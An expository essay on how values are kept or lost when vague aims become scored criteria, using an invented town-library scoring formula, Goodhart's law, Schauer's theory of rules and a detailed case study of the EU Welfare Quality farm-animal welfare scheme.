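# How values are lost or kept when vague aims become criteria, checklists and tests

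## From a vague aim to a test: the steps and the terms

Operationalization means turning a general aim into something people can check. Institutions do it whenever they have to act on a phrase such as "good animal welfare", "safe surgery" or "a fair decision". A farm inspector cannot observe welfare directly, so somebody has to decide beforehand what she will look for, how she will record it and how many bad findings a farm may have before it fails. The result is usually a list of criteria, often with a score, used to reach a verdict that money, treatment or liberty may depend on.

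Here, an aim is what people want before anyone has said how to tell whether they have reached it. Its value content is whatever makes it worth pursuing, including the priorities and exceptions its holders would insist on if asked. An operational criterion is a statement of what counts as meeting the aim, precise enough for different people to apply it the same way. The indicator is what they observe or count to apply the criterion, and it is called a proxy when it stands in for something that nobody can observe directly.

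Some loss between aim and indicator is deliberate. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, the economists Dell and Rambachan (2026) describe measurement as a function that projects a complicated reality onto a much simpler representation. They recall Borges's story of the cartographers who drew a map as large as the empire, which left nothing out and was useless. But different functions keep different features of the same reality and may support different conclusions, so it matters which features are lost, at which step, and whether the people who held the aim would have objected.

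### From aim to verdict

The way from an aim to a verdict has seven steps, though few institutions take them in a clean order:

1. settling which of the aim's several meanings the test will concern;
2. writing criteria for that meaning;
3. choosing the indicators that will show whether a case meets the criteria;
4. setting thresholds, the values at which a count turns into a pass or a fail;
5. aggregating, which means combining several scores, or the scores of several individuals, into one verdict;
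6. using the result, for instance to pay, rank, treat or punish;
7. revising any of the earlier choices in the light of what happened.

In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) developed a four-level scheme for concepts such as democracy, and it fits most of these steps. The first level is the background concept, the broad range of meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, one specific formulation that a researcher or group adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third level consists of indicators, which include any systematic scoring procedure, from a simple count to a complicated index. The fourth consists of the scores for individual cases, which can be classifications such as "democratic" as well as numbers.

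Researchers move down the levels by defining, operationalizing and scoring. They also move back up when an odd score leads them to fix the indicator, amend the definition or reconsider what the word means. Adcock and Collier give an example from Central and South America, where some elected civilian governments had little authority over matters that the military reserved for itself. These countries could score high on democracy under definitions that looked only at procedures. Scholars found such scores implausible, so they added a requirement that the elected government have real power to rule. People who grade one case after another often find their criteria shifting in a similar way without planning it, which is called criteria drift.

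The scheme is for people who describe cases. It ends with the score and does not cover how the result is used. Adcock and Collier count an aggregated index as an indicator. Wallach, Desai and colleagues apply a variant of the four levels to tests of AI systems in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), but they make the rule for combining indicators part of the systematized concept. Their placement has some merit, because deciding how much one good counts against another is a decision about meaning, even when it looks like arithmetic.

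Wallach and colleagues also have a practical reason for separating the definition from the instrument. In their running example, a team wants to measure how much of a system's output demeans social groups. The team first chooses the groups, then lists linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then decides who will count the patterns and under what instructions. Members of the groups can argue with the list much more easily than with a finished classifier, in which the same choices are difficult to see. A related paper, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), describes validity problems as slippage between the levels, for instance when evaluators go straight from a vague idea such as stereotyping to instructions for crowdworkers without defining it.

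### An invented example: the town library

Suppose a town wants its library, which has three branches, to "serve the town well". The council decides this means that people use the branches and can get into them, and it chooses visits, loans and opening hours as indicators. A branch earns one point for every 1,000 visits a year, one for every 2,000 loans a year and one for every hour it opens in a normal week. A branch with at least 100 points keeps its full grant, and a branch with fewer loses a tenth of it.

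| Branch | Visits a year | Loans a year | Weekly hours | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 40,000 | 60,000 | 30 | 40 + 30 + 30 = 100 |
| Southgate | 40,000 | 59,800 | 30 | 40 + 29.9 + 30 = 99.9 |
| Eastfield | 45,000 | 80,000 | 15 | 45 + 40 + 15 = 100 |

At Northgate a librarian spends most afternoons helping people with benefit forms and job applications. Many residents would name that help first if asked what the library is for. This is an omission, a part of the aim that no criterion covers. The loss occurred when the council decided what "serve" would mean, so better counting cannot repair it.

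Another kind of loss is substitution, where a criterion exists but the indicator tracks something other than the aim. The Northgate branch stands between the high street and a car park, and its electronic gate counts everyone who walks through. If 6,000 of its 40,000 visits are shortcuts, only 94 of its 100 points come from people using the library.

Southgate misses the threshold by a tenth of a point, which is 200 loans a year, or about four a week, and loses a tenth of its grant. A branch with 60 points would lose the same share.

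The formula also sets an exchange rate between opening hours and loans. One weekly opening hour earns as much as 2,000 loans a year, so over 52 weeks each hour of opening is worth about 38 loans. No councillor proposed that figure; it follows from the divisors, which a clerk picked to make the columns roughly similar in size. This is a hidden trade-off, an exchange rate between goods that a formula implies but nobody chose openly. It decides the ranking here, since Northgate and Eastfield tie at 100, but Eastfield would lead by 140 to 130 if the clerk had given a point for every 1,000 loans, and Northgate would lead by 85 to 80 with a point for every 4,000.

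Eastfield reaches its 100 points on 15 hours a week, all on weekday mornings, when residents with daytime jobs cannot come. Adding up points allows this kind of compensation, in which a good score on one criterion makes up for a bad score on another. If the council thinks no number of loans can replace evening access, it needs a separate minimum for evening hours, because giving them more weight would only raise the number of loans needed to make up for their absence.

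Adding up points is also a mechanical combination, meaning that a fixed rule turns the evidence into a verdict. The council could instead use holistic judgment, in which a committee weighs the same three columns without a fixed rule. Or it could keep the formula and allow the chief librarian an override, which is a decision to depart from the formula's result.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They follow the psychologists who treat the many procedures for checking validity as different kinds of evidence on a single question.

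They also want researchers to ask that question about the systematized concept, not the background concept. Somebody who doubts that Mexico before 2000 deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy may mean that the indicator measures the chosen definition badly, or that the definition itself is wrong, and these complaints need different answers. The separation is useful in research but creates a problem for public institutions. A library score could be a valid measure of "use and access" and still miss something residents wanted, because the help with forms was dropped before measurement began.

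One check, on content, is whether the indicator leaves out a key element of the definition or includes something foreign to it. Adcock and Collier report an omission that the scholar Paxton found in research on democracy. Several prominent authors had in effect included universal suffrage in their definitions, but their indicators covered only whether men could vote. Including women's suffrage in the indicator changed the findings substantially.

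Another check compares the measure with other measures. Dell and Rambachan draw on the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that no single observation can validate a measure of something like trust or intelligence. Researchers need a network of expectations about what the measure should go along with, what it should differ from, and how stable it should be across settings. The library score should rise and fall with residents' answers in a household survey, and it should not simply reproduce the district's wealth. Agreement between measures can still mislead. Visits and loans both go up with the number of people who live nearby, so the council can learn little about service from their agreement. If a new measure is meant to capture a neglected side of a concept, a very close match with the old measures counts against it.

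AI has made it easy to draft many rival definitions of a concept and test what each implies. Dell and Rambachan welcome this, partly because choosing among the definitions forces researchers to say what distinguishes them. They think a model still cannot determine which definition answers a researcher's question, because that takes theory and knowledge of the setting.

People can check the consequences of using a score only after they have acted on it. Wallach and colleagues list this check, as consequential validity, among the sources of evidence. A year after the council ties grants to points, Southgate may have dropped its story hour for toddlers, which takes staff time and yields few loans. A study before the launch could hardly have shown that. Staff may even come to care about loan figures for their own sake. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, in which people replace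 their own richer values with a simplified, ready-made measure. Evidence from one setting also does not automatically apply to another, so Wallach and colleagues want a fresh check whenever people use an instrument in a new context.

### Goodhart's law

Measures can also become less reliable because people act on them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in the 1970s that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) attributes the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

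Goodhart was thinking of British monetary policy. According to Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, the money supply measure M0 had kept a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity, but the relation broke down when policymakers targeted M0 in the hope of moving the other two. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, applies the law to regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected, and excludes those that were spurious from the start.

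The library example shows both conditions. Northgate's gate has counted people taking shortcuts since the council installed it, and would do so even if nobody read the figures, so it is a poor measure for reasons unrelated to Goodhart's law. Southgate's loans were a decent sign of reading until the grant depended on them. Suppose the branch now cuts its loan period from four weeks to two and counts each renewal as a loan. If one loan in ten leads to an extra renewal, loans rise from 59,800 to 65,780 and the total from 99.9 to 102.9, without any increase in reading. The branch might also leave its doors unlocked in the evening with no one at the desk. This would be empty compliance, which means recording a criterion as met without doing what the criterion was for.

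Targets do not always spoil measures. A thermostat measures and targets the same temperature, and the number of smallpox infections remains an excellent measure for people who want to end smallpox. Davies uses both examples to argue that institutions should target the thing they care about rather than a stand-in for it. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies also points out that Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets in general, since Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the beginning of modern inflation targeting.

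What happens under pressure depends on how the measure and the goal come apart. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure M as the sum of the goal G and a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

Majka and El-Mhamdi then ask what value of the goal G to expect among cases whose measure M exceeds a bar m, as the bar rises. Suppose the goal and the discrepancy ξ are independent, both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more. For a high bar, the expected goal is then roughly m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). If the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy, raising the bar by ten points raises the expected goal by about eight. The correlation between M and G among the highest scorers still falls towards zero, so the measure no longer separates good cases from very good ones, but pursuing it continues to help. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign.

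In their other example, very large discrepancies are much less rare and occur with low values of the goal. The expected value of the goal then falls towards zero as the bar rises. The model selects high scorers but includes nobody who games the score, so it does not cover Southgate's renewals. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, likewise hold that the term "Goodhart's law" covers several distinct failures.

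### Why rules misfit their purposes, and why people want them

A criterion is a kind of rule, and rules misfit mainly because they generalise, not because they are carelessly drafted. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made this argument at length in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarised it the same year in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule wants to spare its guests a nuisance, but the rule also keeps out a well-behaved guide dog (over-inclusion) and does not cover bears or pigs (under-inclusion). A minimum driving age of sixteen errs in both directions if its purpose is to have responsible drivers on the road. Even a rule that seems to fit perfectly may fail in a case nobody imagined, a possibility philosophers call open texture.

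For Schauer, a rule exists only so far as people treat it as a reason to act even where following it gives a worse result than applying its purpose directly. A waiter who corrects a rule against dogs case by case, admitting every dog he thinks harmless, is applying the rule's purpose and treating the rule itself as a rule of thumb. DeCew notes in a review of Schauer's book that Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective.

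People accept the misfit partly because rules let them plan. Southgate's manager knows in October how many loans she needs by December. Schauer accepts this argument but thinks its supporters often overstate it. Rules are also meant to give the same answer to everyone with the same relevant facts, whoever is on duty. But this equality covers only the facts the rule mentions, which is little help to a branch a tenth of a point below the line.

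Schauer puts most weight on limits to power. A police officer may be right that a wiretap without a court order would do good in one case, but whoever designs the system has to consider how often officers would misuse the freedom to make that exception. Schauer compares a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one that produces ten. The designer should prefer the procedure with six, even though each of those mistakes, seen alone, looks like a reason to break the rule. The officer may be reasonable in wanting to depart from the rule and the designer equally reasonable in forbidding it, which Schauer calls the asymmetry of authority. Some limits do not depend on error rates. The United States Congress may not raise the minimum age for senators from thirty to thirty-five, however good its reasons, because it has no authority to make that decision. Gavison (1991), in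 *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, agrees that limiting powers and dividing responsibility are an important function of rules.

The six and the ten are hypothetical, and Schauer does not claim that the comparison always favours the rule. The result depends on who is deciding, about what, and in which institution. He also describes a middle position, which he thinks is largely that of American law, where officials follow the rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. Critics reply that an official cannot know whether such a reason exists without examining everything the rule was meant to save her from examining. Schauer tentatively answers that a glimpse is enough, and that she departs from the rule only when something catches her attention. Institutions that permit overrides face the same difficulty, and a glimpse may not be enough when the form leaves out important facts.

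### Leaving the aim vague

An institution can also decline to write criteria. Schauer contrasts an officer who may fine only drivers who exceed 55 miles an hour with one whose orders are to "keep the peace" or "ensure safe driving". The second officer has to work out for herself what ought to happen in each case.

This kind of vagueness has uses. One councillor wants the library to teach children to read, another wants a warm room for pensioners, and a third wants free internet access, but all of them can vote for a library that serves the town well. If they first had to agree on how many loans an opening hour is worth, they might never fund it. A vague aim also leaves room for events nobody foresaw. When the river floods and Northgate stops lending for a week to shelter families overnight, it plainly serves the town, but it loses points under the formula for the missing loans. A vague aim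 still excludes some readings. Adcock and Collier observe that the meanings people commonly attach to a concept limit its plausible readings, and no reading of "serve the town well" would fit a library that opened only to councillors.

Leaving an aim vague mostly hurts people who want to hold the institution to its word. A council with no criteria can announce every year that its libraries serve the town well, and no one can prove it wrong. Davies used to ask three questions of people who favoured affirmative action in university admissions but opposed quotas. If you never measure who gets in, how can you claim to care? If you measure and then do nothing, how can you claim to care? And if you act on the figures, how does that differ from a quota? He admits that the argument does not hold everywhere, but it is a fair test of whether a commitment is only for show.

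Vague aims also permit arbitrary decisions. One official can praise Eastfield for its loans and her successor can close it for its short hours without either breaking an instruction, so the branch manager has nothing to appeal to. Both problems get worse in a larger system. Davies thinks that management without numbers is just about possible while one person can hold the whole system in her head, but becomes less tenable as the system grows. A chief librarian with three branches can visit them all in an afternoon and see the queue for help with forms, but a ministry with three thousand will know about that queue only if somebody has decided to count it.

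## Scoring the welfare of farm animals

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel uses hen housing to show how designers get from a value to something they can measure. His example, from a lecture summarised in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), has the value of animal welfare at the top. Below it are norms, such as giving a hen enough living space and a nest to lay in. At the bottom are design requirements, such as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

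Designers move down these levels by specifying, which means adding content until a value can guide decisions in a particular setting. They move up by asking what each item is for. The 450 square centimetres are required for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare. Neither step follows by logic alone, and someone with the same value and the same norm could require 600 square centimetres instead.

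Van de Poel sets conditions for an adequate specification. The norms have to be a fitting response to the value and, together, a sufficient one. A design that meets the requirements should also count as meeting the norm. Space and a nest are fitting responses to a hen's needs, but they may not be enough if she also needs to scratch and forage. Few people would say that 450 square centimetres, about three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, is enough living space.

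Before writing norms, designers have to decide what they mean by welfare. According to the institute's account of the lecture, van de Poel discussed this step but left it out of his diagram. In his slides, hosted by the Dutch professional association KNVI, he calls it conceptualization and distinguishes it from specification. Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his method starts from a different point.

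### Cages in European law

A cage built to the figures in the example would now be illegal in the EU. The EU has banned plain battery cages since 2012, according to *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini*, a Romanian news report by G4Food. The "enriched" cages still allowed must give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, 600 of them usable, as well as a nest, litter and perches. In 2025, about 135.2 million hens, or 34.5 per cent of the EU flock, lived in such cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*.

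Many people object to keeping farm animals in cages of any size. Some 1.4 million Europeans signed a citizens' initiative called "End the Cage Age", and in June 2021 the European Commission responded by promising new legislation. The Commission missed its end-of-2023 deadline for proposing that legislation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns*. Campaigners challenged the delay at the EU's Court of Justice, with a hearing set for 5 March 2026 according to Crónica's *Igualdad Animal. Comisión Europea* (2026).

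In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would propose, by the end of the year, to phase out cages for laying hens. According to FarmingUK, a draft leaked in November would require new and refurbished units to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect and give existing cage farms twelve years to convert, possibly until 2040. The Commission was due to present the proposal on 9 December, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate it.

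Rules about floor space and perches concern what a farmer provides. A hen can have everything the rules require and still have a broken bone, which is one reason animal scientists prefer to examine the animals.

### The Welfare Quality scheme

Welfare Quality, an EU-funded research project that began in 2004, set out to score farms and slaughterhouses mainly by the state of their animals. Its designers wanted to advise farmers and inform shoppers, possibly through a label. Assessing a dairy farm with 60 cows takes five to six hours. The assessor walks towards cows to see how close she can get, times how long they take to lie down, looks for lameness and wounds, counts the drinkers and asks the farmer about dehorning.

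The project developed 30 to 50 such measures for each species. A formula turns them into scores from 0 to 100 on twelve criteria, combines these into scores on four principles, and places the farm in one of four categories.

| Principle | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Good feeding | Absence of prolonged hunger; absence of prolonged thirst |
| Good housing | Comfort around resting; thermal comfort; ease of movement |
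| Good health | Absence of injuries; absence of disease; absence of pain from procedures such as dehorning |
| Appropriate behaviour | Social behaviours; other natural behaviours; good human-animal relationship; positive emotional state |

On the farm, some of the aims in this table are measured only indirectly or not at all. Welfare Quality's *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) has no measure of thermal comfort for dairy cows, so a herd suffering in the heat loses no points for it. Dehydration is hard to see until it becomes extreme, so assessors judge thirst by counting the water points and checking whether they work and are clean.

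The last stage uses these cut-offs:

| Category | Every principle above | In addition |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | At least two above 80 |
| Enhanced | 20 | At least two above 55 |
| Acceptable | 10 | At least three above 20 |
| Not classified | – | Farms that miss the minimum for Acceptable |

These figures come from *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare* (Veissier, Jensen and colleagues, 2011). A later paper by members of the same network gives limits that are all five points lower. Veissier's co-authors included animal scientists who had built the scheme and philosophers who later questioned them about it. Together they identified five points at which the scheme depends on a value decision.

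### Whose idea of welfare

Philosophers distinguish several theories of what makes an animal's life go well. On a hedonist theory, only the animal's feelings matter. On a perfectionist theory, it has to live the kind of life that suits its species. A third theory is that the animal should get what it prefers, but animal scientists usually treat preferences as evidence of feelings, so Veissier and colleagues think the practical choice is between feelings and a natural life. A clean, well-run barn may be as good as a pasture if only feelings matter, but the pasture has an advantage by definition if the criterion is a natural life.

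Welfare Quality's scientists began with a single theory, centred on how animals experience their surroundings, and ended with a list meant to satisfy supporters of a second theory as well. The change came partly from asking the public. Miele, Veissier and colleagues (2011), in *Animal welfare*, describe 49 focus groups in seven countries (Veissier and colleagues count 55). The groups included urban mothers, pensioners, young single people and politically active consumers, with gourmets added in Italy and hunters in Norway. A facilitator first asked people what animal welfare meant to them, wrote their answers on a whiteboard and had them rank their concerns. She then showed them the scientists' list and asked what was missing.

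Participants largely accepted the criteria but kept bringing up natural surroundings, which the scientists had treated as a means to good feelings. In response, the scientists added measures of space, outdoor access and natural behaviour such as exploration. The twelfth criterion also differs between descriptions of the scheme. It is "positive emotional state" in the 2009 protocol but "absence of general fear" in *Overall assessment of animal welfare*. The difference matters because a herd of calm but bored cows could do well on fear and badly on positive emotion.

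A scheme built on one theory would have been more consistent but less widely acceptable. Danish researchers later built such a scheme. *A weak point analysis of welfare in Danish dairy herds* describes their protocol, which defines welfare by the animals' feelings and keeps only six of the Welfare Quality criteria for dairy cows, though its designers dropped the others for practical reasons. Some consumers still reject Welfare Quality because they see natural living as a precondition of welfare, while the scheme treats it as one consideration among many, so a farm can do well without offering it.

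### Counting by animal or by criterion

Suppose two farms have two animals each. On the first farm, one animal is injured and the other is frightened. On the second, one animal is both injured and frightened while the other is fine. Each farm has one injury and one case of fear, so a scheme that adds up each problem across the herd gives both the same score. Someone who asks how each animal is doing would probably prefer the first farm, because no animal there has both problems.

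Welfare Quality's researchers chose to combine results across animals for each criterion, rather than first judge each animal's overall welfare. Veissier and colleagues say the main reasons were practical. Meat chickens live for only a few weeks, and an aviary may hold more than 100,000 hens, so nobody can follow each bird. A low score for disease is also more useful to a farmer than knowing that a fifth of the animals are in a poor state.

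These reasons are weaker for dairy cows, which stay on a farm for years. The cattle protocol already has assessors check the same sample of cows for lameness, thinness, wounds and signs of disease. Assessors could therefore identify a thin, lame cow with diarrhoea, but the scoring converts their records into separate herd percentages for each problem. Reporting how many cows have several problems at once would need little extra work in the barn, though it would leave out behaviour that assessors observe in groups.

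### The average animal or the worst-off

Farmers dock piglets' tails, cutting them short, because pigs in barns bite each other's tails. Sandøe, Corr and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating animal welfare indicators*, use this practice to explain a problem that arises whenever someone combines the welfare of several individuals. In a simplified group of 30 pigs with undocked tails, two are severely bitten and 28 are unharmed. Docking every tail hurts all 30 a little, but only one is severely bitten. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, may decide against docking. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the least advantaged, may favour it because one severe case is better than two. Derek Parfit's priority view lies between these positions because it counts every individual but gives a benefit more weight when it goes to someone worse off.

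The animal scientists who had developed the Welfare Quality measures made the judgments that determined how each criterion was scored, although nobody asked them to choose a philosophy. For lameness, they ranked imaginary herds with different numbers of moderately and severely lame cows, then scored the herds from 0 to 100. Analysts derived weights that reproduced the ranking (2 for a moderately lame cow and 7 for a severely lame one) and then fitted a curve to the scores.

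The scientists designed the scoring so that even a small share of severely lame cows lowers a herd's score sharply. A herd with 9 per cent of its cows severely lame scores about 50, whereas a linear scale would give it 91. Moderate lameness also lowers the score. By the protocol's formula, a herd with 10 per cent severely lame cows scores about 47, and one with 5 per cent severely lame and 50 per cent moderately lame scores about 30.

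Veissier and colleagues present the curve as giving more importance to animals in worse condition. But it also makes each additional lame cow count for less as lameness becomes more common in the herd, which the priority view does not support. The first 1 per cent of severely lame cows lowers a herd's score by nearly eight points, while a rise from 40 to 41 per cent lowers it by about half a point. Sandøe, Forkman and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Should the Contribution of One Additional Lame Cow Depend*. Under the priority view, a lame cow has a stronger claim because she is badly off, and having lame neighbours does not weaken it. The curve fits better with a judgment about farmers, for example that a herd with 10 per cent lame cows is already badly run. The curve also gives a farmer with many lame cows few points for curing some of them.

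Danish figures on meat chickens show how much can depend on the choice. Observers score a bird's walk from 0 (a perfect gait) to 5 (unable to walk). Sandøe and colleagues compiled a table showing the percentage of birds at each score in three surveys. The differences between the surveys came largely from changes in breeding.

| Survey | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998/99 | 25.0 | 20.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
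| 2004/05 | 19.5 | 33.2 | 34.1 | 12.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2011 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 83.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Three simple ways of summarising these figures put the surveys in three different orders.

| Method (lower is better) | 1998/99 | 2004/05 | 2011 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 2004/05, 1998/99, 2011 |
| Average of squared scores | 4.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2004/05, 2011, 1998/99 |
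| Percentage of birds at 3 or more | 30.1 | 13.1 | 3.9 | 2011, 2004/05, 1998/99 |

The plain average treats every step on the scale as equally bad. Squaring gives worse scores more weight, so a bird at 4 counts as much as four birds at 2. The last method counts only scores of 3 or higher.

Sandøe and colleagues give a reason for drawing a line near 3. Many birds with higher scores walk normally after a painkiller, which suggests that they were in serious pain. A bird at 2 has an odd gait but can move about and may cope. Few researchers have studied the milder scores. If birds at 2 turn out to be in pain, the case for 2011 becomes much weaker, because 83 per cent of birds were at that score. The ranking of the years therefore depends partly on whether these birds are in pain, but even with better evidence, people would still have to decide how many mild cases equal a severe one.

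### How much a good score may make up for a bad one

Adding up scores, as the library formula does, would let a farm make up for hungry animals with a better water supply. The animal and social scientists whom Welfare Quality consulted did not want this. They thought disease mattered more than injury, but they did not accept that healthy lungs make up for an open wound. An ordinary weighted sum can give disease more weight, but it still lets a good score for disease offset a bad score for injury.

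The designers therefore used an operator called the Choquet integral. With two criteria it takes the lower score and adds a fraction f of the gap between the two:

result = lower score + f × (higher score − lower score)

For scores of 20 and 80, the formula gives their average, 50, when f is 0.5, and 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 when f is 0.2. When f is zero, the result is the lower score, and the higher one cannot compensate for it. The operator can make one criterion more important than the other by using a different value of f depending on which of the two has the lower score.

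The cattle protocol uses the operator to combine the scores for lameness and skin damage. A farm with 40 for skin and 60 for lameness gets 40 + 0.56 × 20, or about 51. A farm with 60 for skin and 40 for lameness gets 40 + 0.31 × 20, or about 46. (The protocol's labels for the two fractions are swapped relative to its worked example. These figures follow the worked example.) The plain average is 50 in both cases, so here the operator gives a below-average result only to the farm whose lower score is for lameness.

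Its effect is stronger when the three health criteria are combined. The calculation starts from the lowest score, adds a fraction of the gap to the middle score and then a fraction of the gap to the highest. In Veissier and colleagues' examples for pigs, the three scores are always 25, 50 and 75, which average 50, but the score for good health comes out between 28 and 35. A farm with 25 for disease, 50 for pain and 75 for injuries gets the lowest result.

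The designers scored disease in dairy cows without the Choquet integral, however. The protocol compares each of eight kinds of health problem with an alarm threshold, then adds up the alarms and warnings. For mastitis, an udder infection, the alarm threshold is 17.5 per cent of cows. A herd in which half the cows have mastitis but nothing else is wrong has one alarm out of a possible eight, and still scores 64.5 for absence of disease. A herd with 18 per cent gets the same score, because it doesn't matter how far a farm exceeds the threshold. The Choquet integral is applied only afterwards, when it combines this fairly good score with the scores for injuries and pain.

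The designers recognised that limiting compensation gives a farmer with low scores on everything almost no credit for fixing one problem. It also makes the scheme depend more on each indicator, since one bad score can pull down the score for the whole principle. This dependence is reasonable for hunger, which assessors judge from the cows' bodies, but risky for thirst, which they judge from the drinkers provided.

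### Ideal standards and attainable ones

A scheme can fix its standards in advance or grade farms against each other. If the top fifth of farms were always rated Excellent, farms with poor welfare could earn the label when the rest of the industry was worse, and a farmer who improved along with everyone else would seem to have made no progress. Fixed standards avoid both problems, but they may be so high that no farm reaches them.

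Welfare Quality chose fixed limits and then checked them against real farms. The animal scientists first scored lameness in dairy cows without knowing how common it was. Most of them scored more leniently once they learned that half the farms had more than 12 per cent lame cows, weighted for severity. The average score for a herd with 10 per cent lame cows rose from 34 to 46, and for one with 30 per cent it rose from 13 to 20. For a herd with 60 per cent, it stayed at 6. The scientists were scoring the same levels of lameness both times, so the higher scores reflect a change in what they thought they could demand.

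A core group of scientists proposed target scores of 20, 55 and 80 for the final categories, and the project's advisory committee agreed. Its members represented farmers, breeders, retailers, vets, animal protection groups and official bodies. The simplest rule would have required a farm to reach the target on all four principles, but this would have left half the dairy farms visited Not classified and the other half only Acceptable. The researchers thought this unrealistic. They chose the looser cut-offs after comparing several rules with the general impressions of observers who had visited the farms.

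Under the designers' rule, a farm can be rated "Enhanced" with scores of 21 for health and 21 for behaviour if its feeding and housing both score above 55. On the original scale, 50 meant neither good nor bad, and a farm scoring below 20 ran a high risk of exclusion from any welfare scheme. Sandøe and colleagues object that the designers seem to have assumed only a minority of commercial farms could be unacceptable. Defenders can reply that a label no farmer can earn gives farmers no reason to improve. But the word "Acceptable" suggests a moral judgment to shoppers, and the scheme's own research found that consumers might describe farms with that rating as "unacceptable, but could be worse".

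### Critics and a revision

Sandøe and colleagues call Welfare Quality the most sophisticated attempt of its kind, but they want a fundamental overhaul. One of their complaints is that its four rounds of aggregation are opaque even to the experts who supplied the judgments. An expert probably understands what she is doing when she says how bad it is for 10 per cent of animals to be lame, but three rounds later she can hardly keep track of how her answer affects the label.

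They also argue that good scores can hide serious problems. In the 2017 study of 44 Danish dairy farms, they found that good scores in other areas hid problems that experts considered unacceptable. They cite a Dutch study of 196 herds by de Vries and colleagues, in which herds with a high rate of lameness were almost never placed in the lowest category. They also cite a 2017 study by de Graaf and colleagues, who found little agreement between the scheme's overall results and the judgments of experts from several European countries. This disagreement is a problem for the scheme because its designers fitted it to expert opinion. But they fitted each stage separately, and experts can agree with every stage without agreeing with the overall result.

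*Sensitivity of the integrated welfare quality® scores to changing values* reports that the number and cleanliness of drinkers had much more influence than mortality or lameness. Heath and colleagues reported in 2014 that the thirst score alone could predict the final category of 88 per cent of farms. No expert had asked for this hidden trade-off, which came from the way the stages fit together. The project ended before the team had time to test for such effects.

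Members of the Welfare Quality network, including Veissier, answered these findings with new formulas. Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows*, replaced the steps in the thirst score with a gradual scale. Take 60 cows with clean, working water bowls and access to at least two of them. The old and new formulas compare as follows:

| Water bowls for 60 cows | Old thirst score | New thirst score |
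|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 3 | 45 |

For disease, nine animal welfare scientists scored different rates of each health problem. The new formula combines the three worst results with a Choquet integral, so a lack of coughing can no longer mask widespread mastitis in a herd's score.

Lardy and colleagues checked the new model against earlier expert judgments. On 44 Danish and Austrian farms, it matched four scientists' overall ratings slightly better than the old model did, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.061). On 60 Dutch farms, the two models matched local vets' ratings equally well. The revision repaired two faulty calculations, but there is little evidence that it brought the overall ratings closer to expert judgment.

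It also does not answer the objection that experts have too much say. Sandøe and colleagues point out that the original questionnaire did not separate how bad a problem is for cows from whether someone ought to act on it. Animal scientists have special knowledge of the first but no special authority on the second. Another study, by Tuyttens and colleagues in Belgium, partly supports both sides. Veissier and colleagues cite it as confirming that the list of measures is sound, while Sandøe and colleagues cite it because farmers, citizens and vegetarians disagreed with one another and with how the scheme combines the measures.

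### Claims that mix fact and value

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for statements such as "cows with access to pasture have better welfare than cows in barns". These are empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgment. Alexandrova developed the idea for research on human well-being. She does not think scientists should avoid mixed claims, but she wants them to state the value judgments openly, find out whether people disagree about them and, where they do, consult the people concerned.

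The pasture claim fits this description. Someone who believes that a good life for a cow is a natural one will accept it almost without data, while someone who cares only about how cows feel will want evidence on pain, fear and pleasure. More observation cannot settle their dispute, because they disagree about what to observe. The chicken surveys fit it too. "Broiler welfare improved between 1998 and 2011" is a claim about real birds, but it is neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone decides how much the mild cases count.

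Even if scientists reported only the percentages and left the verdict to others, their reports would still reflect choices, since someone had to decide that lameness was worth recording and that heat stress in dairy cows could wait. Veissier and colleagues considered a similar approach, publishing several possible scoring models and letting politicians or stakeholders choose. They decided against it, partly because few people outside the field can follow a Choquet integral.

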